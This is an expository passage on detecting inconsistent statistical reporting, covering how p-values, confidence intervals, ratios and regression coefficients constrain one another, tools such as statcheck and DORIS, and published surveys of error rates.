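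For three or more groups, researchers usually report F, which is the variance between the groups divided by the variance within them. The calculation also works for two groups. In the trial, each mean lies 0.40 from the overall mean of 4.44, so the variance between the groups is 25 × (0.40² + 0.40²) = 8.00. The variance within them is the average of the two squared SDs, 1.59. This gives F = 5.03, the square of the unrounded t. A chi-square test compares counts, such as how many people in each group slept well. A checker who has the counts can recompute chi-square without allowing for rounding in them.

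### From a test statistic to p

The p-value for t covers values at least as far from zero as the reported one, in either direction. For F and chi-square, it covers only values at least as large as the reported one. When F compares two groups, its p-value is the same as that of the matching t.

A correlation r first has to become a t:

t = r × √(df/(1 − r²)).

If the sleep researchers had coded treatment as 1 and control as 0 and correlated this code with the ratings, they would have reported r(48) = .31. A correlation that rounds to .31 lies between .305 and .315, so t lies between 2.22 and 2.30 and p between .026 and .031. A reported p of .03 would therefore be consistent with this correlation.

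A rounded p restricts t only loosely. With 48 degrees of freedom, every printed t from 2.17 to 2.31 fits p = .03. If the report gives only p < .05, every t from 2.01 upwards fits. Edits to the degrees of freedom are even harder to catch, because t(28) = 2.24 and t(498) = 2.24 both give a p that rounds to .03. Someone could claim 500 participants instead of 50 and leave t and p alone. The group summaries would expose this edit, since 250 people per group with the same means and SDs would give a t of 7.09.

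### How statcheck works

Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp wrote statcheck, an R package. It first converts a PDF or HTML file to plain text. HTML converts more reliably because some journals' PDFs use images for signs such as "=" and "<", which the conversion loses.

The program then searches the text for complete test results in American Psychological Association (APA) style, such as "t(48) = 2.24, p = .03". It recognises t, F, r, chi-square and Z, as well as Q, which meta-analysts use to test whether studies differ by more than chance. Finally, it recomputes each p and compares it with the printed value.

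The allowance for rounding can decide whether a result passes. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, by Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), gives the example t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, but the reported value could have been rounded from a t as high as 2.05, which gives p = .0498, so statcheck does not flag the result.

A mismatch is a decision error if the printed p is significant and the recomputed one is not, or the reverse. The developers used to call this a "gross inconsistency". Statcheck counts p = .05 as significant because most researchers do. Nuijten and colleagues inspected 236 such results and found that researchers had treated 94.3% of them as significant. As a result, a p-value slightly above .05 can pass the check. In the statcheck manual's example, t(99) = 1.95, p = .05, the recomputed p is .054, which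 rounds to .05.

A one-tailed test is for a difference in the predicted direction only, and its p is half the two-tailed p if the result goes that way. Statcheck treats every test as two-tailed unless the user turns on a setting that searches the article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If any of these words appears anywhere in the article, the program accepts a mismatched p that would be correct for a one-tailed test. For example, it would then accept t(48) = 1.82, p < .05, although the two-tailed p is .075.

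A single mention covers every test in the article. If the sleep report contained the word "directional", an editor could change p from .03 to .01 without triggering a flag, because half of .0298 rounds to .01.

### Error rates in published articles

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals and found tests the software could read in 16,695 of them. Two later surveys used statcheck in other fields. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* (Colombo, Duev and colleagues, 2018) covers studies that test philosophical questions by experiment. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics* (Etemady and Roettger, 2025) covers thirteen journals.

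| Field and years | p-values | Inconsistent | Decision errors | Articles with an inconsistency | Articles with a decision error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 1985–2013 | 258,105 | 9.7% | 1.4% | 49.6% | 12.9% |
| Experimental philosophy, 1993–2016 | 2,558 | 6.3% | 0.5% | 38.7% | 6.4% |
| Experimental linguistics, 2000–2023 | 82,991 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 49% | 12% |

The percentages of articles cover only those with tests that statcheck could read. They are much higher than the percentages of p-values because one mistake is enough to count an article, and the psychology articles had a median of 11 tests. Articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* report so many tests that the journal had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6%, despite having one of the lowest rates per p-value. Nuijten and Polanin report that 39.1% of the 87 meta-analyses with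 readable tests contained an inconsistency and 8% contained a decision error.

Decision errors are biased towards significance. In psychology, 1.56% of the p-values reported as significant were decision errors, compared with 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant. In linguistics, 68% of the decision errors turned a nonsignificant result into a significant one. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that researchers may round p down on purpose or check a welcome result less carefully, or that journals may be more likely to publish the mistakes that produce significance. The counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

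Etemady and Roettger also read the sentences around 164 decision errors to see whether the errors affected the articles' claims, and could interpret 155. In 132 cases (85%), the stated conclusion matched the printed p. In the other 23, it matched the recomputed p, which suggests that the articles' authors knew the correct result and mistyped it.

Misreported degrees of freedom can also cause an inconsistency. Colombo and colleagues excluded one article in which all 15 chi-square tests failed, including χ²(120) = 9.8, p = .002, for which statcheck recomputed a p of 1. They suspected wrong degrees of freedom, among other possibilities. With one degree of freedom, a chi-square of 9.8 has a p of .002, so the 120 may be the number of participants, printed where the degrees of freedom should be.

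### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

Statcheck's arithmetic is sound. Nuijten and colleagues found that p-values computed in R and Excel agreed to ten decimal places. Critics instead complain that statcheck does not read some tests, misreads other statistics, and flags some correct p-values.

In their first validity check, Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 49 articles that other researchers had already checked by hand. It detected 67.5% of the 1,148 results. Most of the results it missed had another statistic between the test statistic and the p-value (201 results) or were in a table (150). The statcheck website now gives a detection rate of about 60% for typical psychology journals.

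Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tried 187 short test strings. Statcheck correctly recomputed the ten results that it should handle. Another 21 strings used formats it could not read, including a semicolon before the p-value, square brackets around the degrees of freedom, and a comma in a large number. The remaining 156 used every letter of the alphabet as the name of a test statistic, in three notations, and statcheck treated most of them as chi-square. Articles do not report tests with names like A(12), so these strings do not show how often the program misreads real articles. But they include R², a common measure of model fit, which statcheck also treated as chi-square.

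The formats that statcheck cannot read matter more for hand edits. If an editor changes p to .30 and also replaces the comma with a semicolon, statcheck no longer reports the contradiction. Böschen points out that many results may pass the check only because the program did not detect them.

The complaint about correct p-values came from Schmidt (2016), a psychologist whose own work statcheck had flagged. In 2016, statcheck's reports began to appear automatically on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt went through the report on one of his articles. Statcheck had read 86 of the article's 98 tests and flagged 18. He counted four of those as real errors and 14 as false alarms.

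Most of the false alarms came from a correction used when researchers compare the same people under several conditions. The usual F test assumes that the differences between conditions have the same variance for every pair of conditions. If they do not, researchers can multiply both degrees of freedom by a number below 1, which raises p. They conventionally report the corrected p with the original degrees of freedom, as Schmidt did for F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053. Statcheck computed p = .038 from the uncorrected degrees of freedom and flagged a decision error. If Schmidt had forgotten the correction and reported .038, statcheck would not have flagged the result.

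One of the 14 false alarms looks like a real error, unless statcheck also misread the digits. The report lists a chi-square of 0.13 with one degree of freedom and a p of .929, but that chi-square gives a p of .72.

In *Statcheck response* (2016), the developers replied that they had stated the tool's shortcomings in their publications and had compared its results with manual checks. They had also argued that corrections for multiple tests were too rare to distort their survey, since only 0.3% of the articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction. Schmidt found the word in 7.6% of about 800 papers on his own computer. These were not a random sample, but the developers later agreed that they had underestimated how common corrections were. Their follow-up study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), found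 that corrections still did not explain the high error rates.

The follow-up study also reported that statcheck flagged between 85.3% and 100% of the inconsistent results, depending on the settings and assumptions, and passed between 96% and 100% of the consistent ones. From the same data, Schmidt calculated that statcheck catches only 51.8% of inconsistent results, based on 29 correct flags and an estimated 27 misses. The rates differ because Schmidt also counted errors among the 435 of 1,120 tests that statcheck did not read. If five of the misses were among the tests it did read, statcheck caught 29 of the 34 errors there, or 85.3%. The other 22 misses would then be Schmidt's estimate of the errors among the unread tests.

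The lower figure is the relevant one for checking whether a whole article is free of such errors, since the higher one measures only how well statcheck judges the results it has read. Even a highly accurate program can raise many false alarms when errors are rare. By Schmidt's count, 19 of the 48 flags were wrong, although statcheck passed about 97% of the consistent results it read.

Better extraction could solve part of the problem without changing the arithmetic. In the bachelor's thesis *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, Pleunes (2025) used a language model to find test results and an ordinary script to recompute p. In articles whose HTML version contained every test, this method detected 98.4% of the tests, with an accuracy between 97% and 99%. A similar script for GRIM did poorly, partly because the mean, the sample size and the type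 of data often appear in different parts of an article. A program that recomputes t from group summaries would also have to collect scattered figures.

### Four edits to the test result

Suppose an editor changes p from .03 to .30 to hide the benefit in the sleep trial. Statcheck recomputes .03 from t(48) = 2.24 and flags a decision error, because the recomputed p is significant and the printed one is not. An honest report could also print t(48) = 2.24 with p = .30 if the researchers had corrected p for ten tests.

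If the editor changes t to 1.24 and leaves p at .03, statcheck recomputes p as .22 and again flags a decision error. This time a correction for multiple tests cannot explain the mismatch, because such corrections raise p and the printed value is too low. In Schmidt's article, too, the four errors he accepted were those with a printed p below the recomputed one. A one-tailed test would not explain the mismatch either, since half of .22 is .11.

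An editor who changes t to 1.24 and p to .22 gets past statcheck because the two values match, but the means and SDs still give a t between 2.21 and 2.28. The editor could remove this contradiction by lowering the treated mean to 4.48, which reduces the difference to 0.44. But a mean of 4.48 with an SD of 1.21 fails GRIMMER. The ratings add up to 112, so the sum of their squares must be even, and the only whole number that fits the reported mean and SD is 537. Changing the SD to 1.19 fixes this, and the new means and SDs give a t of 1.24. The editor has now changed four numbers, but the printed difference, standard error and confidence interval still come from the original result.

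The fourth edit changes t from 2.24 to −2.24, which makes the treatment look harmful. Statcheck passes the result because a two-tailed p counts both directions, so .03 is still correct. Recomputing t from the group summaries gives the right size, but the sign depends on which mean the checker subtracts from the other. By default, R orders the groups alphabetically and subtracts the second mean from the first, so it would give −2.24 for the original data if the groups were called "control" and "treated". The minus sign is a contradiction only if the report shows the order of subtraction, as the sleep trial does by printing a difference of 0.80. If the researchers had reported F(1, 48) = 5.03 instead, there would be no sign to change, because F is the same whichever group slept better.

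A one-tailed p depends on the direction of the effect. If the researchers had predicted a benefit, the correct p would be .015 for t = 2.24 and .985 for t = −2.24. According to the statcheck manual, the program wrongly flags a correct one-tailed p when the result goes against the prediction. Böschen notes that it never checks the direction of a one-tailed test. It would therefore accept t = −2.24 with p = .015 if the one-tailed setting were on and the report mentioned a one-tailed test.

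## Coefficients, standard errors and confidence intervals that do not fit together

The editor who lowered the treated mean to 4.48 and changed t to 1.24 still has to change the difference printed below the table from 0.80 to 0.44 to match the new means. The new difference lies inside the printed confidence interval, 0.08 to 1.52, so a reader who checks only whether the interval contains the estimate will find nothing wrong. But that interval is centered on 0.80. For a difference of 0.44, it should run from −0.27 to 1.15, which includes zero, as it should when p is .22, whereas the printed interval excludes zero.

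### One row of a regression table

The same relations hold in regression tables, the usual way to present results in economics. A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one variable when the others stay the same. Each row gives a coefficient b, which is the expected change in the outcome when that variable rises by one unit, and usually its standard error in brackets. Many tables print stars instead of p-values, with a key that links the number of stars to thresholds for p. Three identities connect the figures in a row:

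t = b/SE

95% confidence interval = b ± c × SE

stars = the threshold that p falls below, where p follows from t and the degrees of freedom

Here c is the critical value, the t at which p is .05. It is 1.96 in large samples and 2.01 with the sleep trial's 48 degrees of freedom. A checker can also work backwards from the interval, since b is the midpoint of the two limits and the SE is the distance between them divided by 2c.

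An invented row from a large study has a coefficient of 0.42, an SE of 0.15, two stars and an interval from 0.13 to 0.71. One star means p < .05, two mean p < .01 and three mean p < .001. Allowing for rounding, t lies between 0.415/0.155 = 2.68 and 0.425/0.145 = 2.93, so p lies between .003 and .007 and two stars are correct. If an editor changes the coefficient to 0.12, t is at most 0.125/0.145 = 0.86 and p is at least .39, so the two stars cannot be correct.

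The checker first has to read the key that explains the stars. Economists often give one star for p < .1, two for p < .05 and three for p < .01, and the original row would need three stars under that key.

Stars are a coarse check because each number of stars covers a wide range of p-values. With an SE of 0.15, any coefficient from 0.37 to 0.51 fits two stars. The interval is a much stricter check because its midpoint must lie between 0.415 and 0.425, so 0.42 is the only two-decimal coefficient that fits. The table shows what each check finds after several edits to the row.

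| Edit | Stars | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 0.12 | fails | fails |
| Coefficient 0.45 | passes | fails |
| SE 0.13 | passes | fails |
| Stars removed | fails | fails, because it excludes zero |
| Coefficient −0.42 | passes | fails |
| Coefficient −0.42, interval −0.71 to −0.13 | passes | passes |

The last edit reverses the row correctly. The editor changes the sign of the coefficient and both confidence limits, then swaps the limits so that the lower one comes first. The SE, p-value and stars stay the same. The row then passes every check that uses only its own figures, but the intercept and any interaction terms elsewhere in the table may no longer be consistent with it.

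### Rounding and degrees of freedom

When a table prints few digits, the star check can be useless. With a printed coefficient of 0.02 and an SE of 0.01, t may be anything from 0.015/0.015 = 1 to 0.025/0.005 = 5. The p-value could be .32 or less than one in a million, so any number of stars is possible. If the table prints one more digit, giving 0.020 and 0.010, t lies between 1.86 and 2.16.

Pütz and Bruns (2021), in *The (Non-)Significance of Reporting Errors in Economics*, give a similar example, a coefficient of 0.019 with an SE of 0.010. Because both numbers are rounded, p could be anywhere between .04 and .08, so they accept the row whether or not it is reported as significant at the .05 level.

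An editor could hide a change by printing fewer decimals. Rounded to one decimal, the invented row becomes 0.4 with an SE of 0.2, which is consistent with any t from 1.4 to 3.0. But if only one of two matched copies has the coarser figures, a reviewer has a fair reason to prefer the other copy.

Whether a star is correct also depends on the degrees of freedom. Bruns, Herwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical reporting errors in economics*, show this with an invented table in which one star means p < .1. The critical value of t for p = .1 is 1.645 in a large sample but 1.725 with 20 degrees of freedom. With 20 degrees of freedom, then, a t of 1.70 should not have a star, and neither should a t of 1.65. A checker who applies the large-sample value to small samples will miss some incorrect stars and flag some rows that correctly have none.

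The degrees of freedom can be much smaller than the number of observations suggests. In a study of 3,000 pupils from 21 schools, for example, many economists would cluster the standard errors by school because pupils at the same school resemble one another. The statistics package Stata would then base the degrees of freedom on the number of schools, which gives 20 instead of nearly 3,000.

With a few hundred independent observations, the choice between the large-sample critical value and the one from the t-distribution hardly matters. *Confidence intervals*, a section of an online statistics course, uses the large-sample value to calculate an interval of 73.80 to 76.84 for the average blood pressure of 252 people with diabetes. Using the t-distribution would move each limit by less than 0.01.

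### Ratios and their intervals

Medical studies often report a ratio instead of a difference. A risk ratio divides the probability of an outcome in one group by the probability in another. An odds ratio does the same with the odds, which are the number of people who have the outcome divided by the number who do not. A hazard ratio compares how fast events such as deaths occur in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and none of these ratios can be negative.

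The standard interval for a ratio is not symmetric around the estimate. Doubling and halving a risk are opposite effects of the same size, but 2 is further from 1 than 0.5 is. Taking logarithms removes this imbalance, so software usually calculates the interval for the log of the ratio and then converts the limits back.

*Re-interpreting conventional interval estimates taking into account bias and extra-variation* has a worked example. In an invented study of a rare disease, 20 of 120 people with the disease and 200 of 2,000 without it had some exposure, which gives an odds ratio of 1.8. The SE of its logarithm is the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts:

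SE = √(1/20 + 1/100 + 1/200 + 1/1800) = 0.256.

The interval for the log odds ratio is ln 1.8 ± 1.96 × 0.256, or 0.086 to 1.090. Converted back, it runs from 1.09 to 2.97. The upper limit is further from 1.8 than the lower one is, but 1.8/1.09 and 2.97/1.8 are both about 1.65. Hence the estimate is the geometric mean of the limits, the square root of their product:

ratio = √(lower limit × upper limit).

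This check does not need the SE, the sample size or p. It also works if the report does not give the confidence level, because the limits of 90%, 95% and 99% intervals all have the same geometric mean.

A ratio of 1.50 fits an interval from 1.10 to 2.05 because the square root of 1.10 × 2.05 is 1.50. If an editor reverses the finding by dividing 1 by each number and swapping the limits, the result is 0.67 (0.49 to 0.91). This also passes the check, because the square root of 0.49 × 0.91 is 0.67.

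Someone who treats a ratio like a difference might instead type 0.67 (0.40 to 0.95), with limits almost equally far from the estimate. That spacing is the mistake, because the estimate should be the geometric mean of the limits. The geometric mean of 0.40 and 0.95 is 0.62, and rounding allows only 0.611 to 0.622. With an estimate of 0.67 and a lower limit of 0.40, the upper limit should be about 1.12, and the result would not be significant. The typed result still looks plausible because the limits are evenly spaced, the estimate is inside the interval, and the interval excludes 1.

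The p-value is another check. The SE of the log ratio is the distance between the logs of the limits divided by 2 × 1.96, and the log of the ratio divided by that SE is z, the large-sample counterpart of t. For 1.50 (1.10 to 2.05), the SE is 0.159, z is 2.55 and p is .01, and the correct reversal has the same p. The faulty edit gives an SE of 0.22, a z of −1.81 and a p of .07, even though its interval excludes 1.

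Rounding can also weaken the ratio check, especially after a reversal. A ratio of 20.00 (5.00 to 80.00), reversed and rounded to two decimals, becomes 0.05 (0.01 to 0.20). A lower limit printed as 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so every printed ratio from 0.03 to 0.06 fits those limits. A checker who ignored rounding would calculate 0.0447 from the printed limits, round it to 0.04, and flag the correct 0.05. Printing the reversed figures with three or four decimals avoids both the weak check and the false flag.

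### How many people an interval requires

The ratio check does not detect an edit that narrows an interval without moving its geometric mean. For example, changing 1.50 (1.10 to 2.05) to 1.50 (1.30 to 1.73) makes the estimate look far more precise, but the new interval still passes. Peter Lee published a way to catch such edits in *Statistics in Medicine* in 1999. *Overstating the evidence* explains that the SE of a log odds ratio depends on the four counts in the table, so a small SE requires a large sample.

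For a given total N, the SE is smallest when each of the four cells holds N/4 people. The variance V, the square of the SE, is then 4 × 4/N = 16/N. With unequal cells it is larger, so every reported variance requires

N ≥ 16/V.

The original interval of 1.10 to 2.05 requires at least 621 people after allowing for rounding, and the narrower one requires almost 2,900. If the reported sample size is 800, no set of answers could produce the narrower interval.

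The limit is loose when the cells are very unequal. In the rare-disease example, a total of 2,120 people could give an SE as low as 0.087, about a third of the correct 0.256. Lee also worked out minimum numbers for pairs of cells and for single cells, which are more useful here. With 120 diseased people, the variance must be at least 4/120, so the SE is at least 0.183. The 20 exposed people with the disease raise the minimum SE to √(1/20) = 0.224. An SE edited to 0.15 would pass the check on the total but fail the other two.

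A false standard error in one study can distort a meta-analysis even if that study's ratio is correct, because meta-analyses combine the results of several studies and usually give the more precise ones more weight. *Overstating the evidence* describes a *BMJ* meta-analysis of passive smoking that included at least one study with too few people to achieve the precision it reported.

*A note regarding Lee's checks for minimum numbers of subjects* warns that the checks require more care with risk ratios. Lee had in mind studies that follow people over time and in which few develop the disease, but outcomes in clinical trials are often much more common. Suppose 90 of 100 treated people recover, compared with 60 of 100 controls. The risk ratio is 1.50, and its correct interval is 1.26 to 1.78. The variance of the log risk ratio is only 0.0078, so the formula for odds ratios would give a minimum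 of more than 2,000 people, and a sound trial of 200 would wrongly fail the check.

### Surveys of published ratios and coefficients

In *Algorithmic identification of discrepancies between published ratios and their reported confidence intervals*, Georgescu and Wren (2017) used a program to find ratios, intervals and p-values in the abstracts of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles, and compare the values that depend on one another. According to Retraction Watch's *Will scientific error checkers become as ubiquitous as spell-checkers?* (2019), they analysed almost half a million figures. Up to 7.5% of the figures were discrepant, and for 1.44% of all figures, correcting the calculation would have changed the study's conclusion about significance.

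Wren told Retraction Watch that about 14% of the discrepancies seemed systematic, meaning that a paper repeated the same type of error more often than chance would explain. He suggested that the researchers did not know how to do the calculation or that a spreadsheet had copied one mistake into many results.

A later survey, *Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019* (Barnett and Wren, 2019), covered over 968,000 ratio intervals from abstracts and over 350,000 from full texts. The estimate lay outside its interval in 0.7% of the abstract intervals and 0.9% of the full-text ones. The samples differ from Georgescu and Wren's, but the gap between these rates and 7.5% suggests that a reader who only checks whether the interval contains the estimate would miss most discrepancies.

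Barnett and Wren also found far too many intervals that only just exclude 1, which they attribute to selective analysis and publication. These intervals can pass every check described here, because a correctly calculated interval from a selectively chosen analysis still has the right centre and width.

The two surveys of economics compared coefficients with significance stars. Pütz and Bruns examined 30,993 tests that addressed the research questions of 370 articles published between 2005 and 2011 in the *American Economic Review*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. Nine in ten of the tests appeared as a coefficient with an SE. In one row, a coefficient of 0.167 with an SE of 0.128 was marked significant at the .1 level, although p was about .19.

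Their program flagged 635 tests, in half of the articles. Pütz and Bruns then asked the articles' authors about the flags and tried to rerun the analyses behind those that remained unexplained. They were able to rerun 123 tests. All 29 flags for too many stars proved correct, but only 49 of the 94 for too few did. The program had wrongly flagged the other 45 because it applied large-sample critical values to small samples. From the replies and reruns, Pütz and Bruns estimated that 411 of the 635 flags were real errors.

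For 150 of the flagged tests, the articles' authors could identify the wrong figure. The significance stars were wrong in 135 cases, the standard error in 12 and the coefficient in three. The most common explanation was a mistake in moving results from the statistics program to the manuscript. A changed coefficient can trigger the same flag as a misplaced star, but an ordinary mistake is more likely to be in the stars.

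Bruns and colleagues automated these checks with DORIS, a tool that reads tables in the web versions of articles. They applied it to 578,132 tests from 3,746 articles published between 1998 and 2016 in 31 economics journals. DORIS estimates the degrees of freedom from the table and allows for rounding. It excludes articles that mention one-sided tests because it cannot identify which tests are one-sided.

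The two teams use "strong error" for a decision error, which here means that the stars and the recomputed p-value lead to different conclusions about whether a result is significant. The significance threshold is the one used in the article, usually .1 in economics.

| Survey | Figures checked | Any mismatch | Mismatch about significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgescu and Wren | almost 500,000 | up to 7.5% | 1.44% |
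| Pütz and Bruns | 30,993 | 1.33% | 0.49% |
| Bruns and colleagues | 578,132 | 1.67% | 0.46% |

A star check detects a wrong number only if the error moves p across a significance threshold, whereas a ratio check can detect a small shift in the estimate or in either confidence limit. The lower rates in economics therefore do not show that economists make fewer mistakes.

In the DORIS survey, 30.9% of articles had at least one strong error, compared with 21.6% in Pütz and Bruns's survey. DORIS extracted every test it could detect, about 154 per article, compared with about 84 in Pütz and Bruns's survey. For a fairer picture of the errors that matter, Bruns and colleagues also counted only the main tests, defined as those in the first three rows of tables that were neither in an appendix nor labelled as robustness checks. Of the 3,677 articles with such tests, 547 (14.88%) had a strong error.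 *Automated Interpretation of Statistical Tables to Assess Reporting Errors*, a conference abstract by Bruns, Herwartz and colleagues on the same data, gives this share as 14.8%, although 547/3,677 rounds to 14.9%.

The main tests also show a bias towards significance. Assuming that the stars were wrong and the other figures right, 0.72% of the non-significant results were starred as significant, while 0.39% of the significant results lacked the stars they should have had. Across all tests the two rates were almost equal, at 0.49% and 0.44%.

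These figures depend on extensive manual checking. DORIS initially flagged 13,969 strong errors, but only 5,316 remained after a manual check. The tool misread 1.2% of the tests in a validation sample, which, as with statcheck, is enough to cause many false alarms. The team then removed 139 articles, mostly because they mislabelled the numbers in brackets, for example by calling standard errors t-values. One such mistake in the note below a table can make nearly every row fail, even if every number is correct. Removing these articles left 2,675 strong errors.

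### Correct results that fail the checks

Figures that fail one of these checks may still be correct if the software used another method, since the identities describe the standard interval, which is not the only valid one. Suppose that 10 of the sleep trial's 25 treated people slept through the night, compared with 3 of the 25 controls. The odds ratio is 4.89, with a standard interval from 1.15 to 20.79. Fisher's exact test, which calculates p directly from the probabilities of the possible tables, gives p = .051. Both calculations are correct, even though the interval excludes 1 and p is above .05.

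GraphPad, which makes statistics software, warns in its knowledge base that the p value from Fisher's exact test and the confidence interval for the odds ratio or risk ratio can disagree about significance, because the p value is exact and the intervals are only approximate.

A p-value and a confidence interval can disagree even when both are exact. Eddings describes a table in *Fisher's exact test two-sided idiosyncrasy* in which 2 of 33 cases and 136 of 15,668 controls had an exposure. The odds ratio is 7.37 and Stata's exact test gives p = .034, but Stata's exact interval runs from 0.85 to 29.4, which includes 1.

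The p-value and the interval disagree because the possible tables are spread unevenly around the one expected by chance. To get a two-sided p, Stata adds the probabilities of all the tables that are no more likely than the observed one. Here all of those tables show a positive association, so the two-sided p equals the one-sided p. The interval comes from two one-sided tests, each with a threshold of .025. The one-sided p of .034 is above that threshold, so the interval includes 1. Doubling the one-sided p, another common method, would give .068, which is consistent with the interval.

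This result also fails the ratio check. The geometric mean of 0.85 and 29.4 is about 5.0, well below 7.37. The standard interval for the same counts, 1.75 to 31.1, has the right geometric mean and excludes 1.

Profile-likelihood intervals can be lopsided too. They contain every value of the ratio that makes the data nearly as probable as the best estimate does. For the ten treated people and three controls who slept through the night, the interval runs from about 1.26 to 24.6, and its geometric mean is 5.6, compared with the estimate of 4.89. If a paper gives this interval without naming the method, a checker who expects the standard one will flag it.

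A bootstrap interval comes from drawing many new samples from the original data, repeating the analysis on each, and seeing how much the estimates vary. It need not be symmetric on any scale. Pütz and Bruns's own regression table contains such intervals, which come from 5,000 bootstrap samples according to a note below the table. They estimated how the chance of a strong error in an article varied with the availability of its code, and report a coefficient of −1.291 with a 90% interval from −2.180 to −0.285. The interval's midpoint is −1.23, a difference too large to come from rounding but one that bootstrapping can produce.

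A checker can also assume the wrong confidence level. In their conference abstract, Bruns and colleagues associate journals' data and code policies with 15% more tables per article (interval 7% to 23%, p = .002). This is a 90% interval, so the SE is 8/1.645 = 4.9 percentage points, t is 3.1 and p is .002, which matches the abstract. A checker who assumed a 95% interval would get p = .0002 and wrongly flag the result. Barnett and Wren could not determine the level for 11% of the intervals they collected, although 99.7% of the rest were 95% intervals.

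Sometimes the significance stars belong to a different estimate from the one printed. Economists who study yes-or-no outcomes often use a probit model, whose coefficients are hard to interpret, so they may print the estimated change in probability and its SE but keep the stars from the original coefficient. Pütz and Bruns traced 45 false positives to this kind of reporting, 26 of them in one article.

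Odds ratios can cause the same confusion. If a table prints the ratio of 1.50 with an SE converted to the ratio scale, the SE is about 0.24. Dividing 1.50 by 0.24 gives 6.3, but that tests whether the ratio differs from zero, when the null value is one. The correct z, calculated from the logarithms, is still 2.55.

These exceptions don't excuse every mismatch. For example, the faulty edit, 0.67 (0.40 to 0.95), can't be explained as an exact interval from a small study. If 20 people fell ill where 30 were expected, the ratio would be 0.67 and the usual exact interval 0.41 to 1.03. That interval is also lopsided, but it includes 1, and its geometric mean is 0.65, while the edited interval's is 0.62. Similarly, if someone changes an estimate of 0.42 to 0.12 but leaves its SE of 0.15 and two stars in place, no choice of method can explain the result unless the stars or the SE belong to something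 else.

A different method of calculating confidence intervals usually affects every row that uses it, so if nine ratios in a table equal the geometric means of their confidence limits and the tenth does not, the method is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

A mismatch of this kind does no more harm to a comparison of matched copies than Mahoney's typing error, as long as both copies have it. Correctly reversing Eddings's odds ratio gives 0.136 (0.034 to 1.18), still with p = .034. The interval still includes 1, and the estimate still differs from the geometric mean of its limits by the same factor.

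## Changed labels and signs that leave the arithmetic intact

A correctly reversed odds ratio passes every check that the original passed, because the reversed numbers describe data that could exist. The same is true of any edit that someone could reproduce by altering the raw records and rerunning the analysis. An editor can make such an edit without the raw data, but she has to know how the change in the records would alter each printed figure.

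### Complete reversals

The simplest reversal swaps the names of the two groups. In the sleep trial, someone could do this by changing "treated" to "control" and "control" to "treated" throughout the 50 records. The ratings stay as they are, so the group now called treated has a mean of 4.04 and an SD of 1.31. The difference becomes 4.04 − 4.84 = −0.80. The two terms in the formula for the standard error, √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂), change places, which leaves the standard error the same. So t becomes −2.24, the confidence interval runs from −1.52 to −0.08, and the two-tailed p is still .03.

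An editor can also leave the groups alone and reverse the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, each rating x becomes 8 − x, so a 7 turns into a 1 and a 4 stays a 4. If a group's mean was M, its new mean is 8 − M, which gives 3.16 for the treated group and 3.96 for the control group. Each rating's distance from its mean becomes

(8 − x) − (8 − M) = −(x − M).

Only the sign of each rating's distance from the mean changes, so the squared distances and the SD stay the same. The difference is 3.16 − 3.96 = −0.80, and t and the interval change sign as before. The new ratings are still whole numbers from 1 to 7, so the results still pass GRIM, GRIMMER and SPRITE.

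The editor can even reverse the scale's labels while leaving every figure in the report unchanged and correct. If 1 now means "very well" and 7 means "very badly", the treated group's 4.84 describes worse sleep than the control group's 4.04.

Reversing the scale affects more of the report than exchanging the groups does. Suppose the trial had admitted only people who rated their sleep 3 or lower beforehand. Reversing those earlier ratings would make them 5 or higher, so the copy would describe a trial of bad sleepers who had rated their sleep as good. Exchanging the groups avoids this problem because every rating keeps its value.

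Reversing a ratio means taking its reciprocal. An odds ratio R from four counts is (a/b)/(c/d). Exchanging the groups turns it into (c/d)/(a/b), which is 1/R. The standard error of its logarithm, √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), uses the same four counts and does not change. The interval for the logarithm therefore goes from ln R ± 1.96 × SE to −ln R ± 1.96 × SE. Converting back from logarithms, the original limits L and U become 1/U and 1/L. An odds ratio of 1.50 (1.10 to 2.05) therefore reverses to 0.67 (0.49 to 0.91), which passes the ratio-interval check.

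Risk ratios and hazard ratios also turn into their reciprocals when the groups are swapped, but swapping the two outcomes inverts only the odds ratio. Suppose 90 of 100 treated people and 60 of 100 controls recover, so the risk ratio for recovery is 1.50. If the editor swaps the headings "recovered" and "did not recover", the table shows 10 treated people and 40 controls recovering, and the risk ratio becomes 0.25 rather than 0.67, the reciprocal of 1.50. The odds ratio goes from 6 to 1/6.

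### Regression tables and the intercept

An editor who reverses only the coefficient in a regression table has done half of the work. The sleep trial's result can be written as the regression y = a + bT, where T is 1 for treated people and 0 for controls. The intercept a is the control mean, 4.04, and the slope b is the difference, 0.80. To exchange the groups, define a new variable T* = 1 − T and substitute 1 − T* for T:

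y = a + b(1 − T*) = (a + b) − bT*.

Exchanging the group labels changes the slope from b = 0.80 to −0.80 and the intercept from a = 4.04 to a + b = 4.84. If the editor changes only the slope, the regression gives treated people a mean of 4.04 − 0.80 = 3.24. The table of means gives 4.84 for them, or 4.04 if she has exchanged the labels there, so the two tables contradict each other either way. Changing the mean in the table to 3.24 would not help, because a mean of 3.24 with an SD of 1.21 fails the GRIMMER test.

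The intercept's standard error may have to change too. With 25 people in each group it is 0.25 under either coding. With 15 treated people and 35 controls, it would rise from 0.22 to 0.33, because the intercept would now be the mean of the smaller group.

Reversing the scale gives a different intercept, 8 − 4.04 = 3.96, with the same slope of −0.80. If the model adjusts for other variables, such as age, reversing the scale also changes the sign of their coefficients, but exchanging the groups does not.

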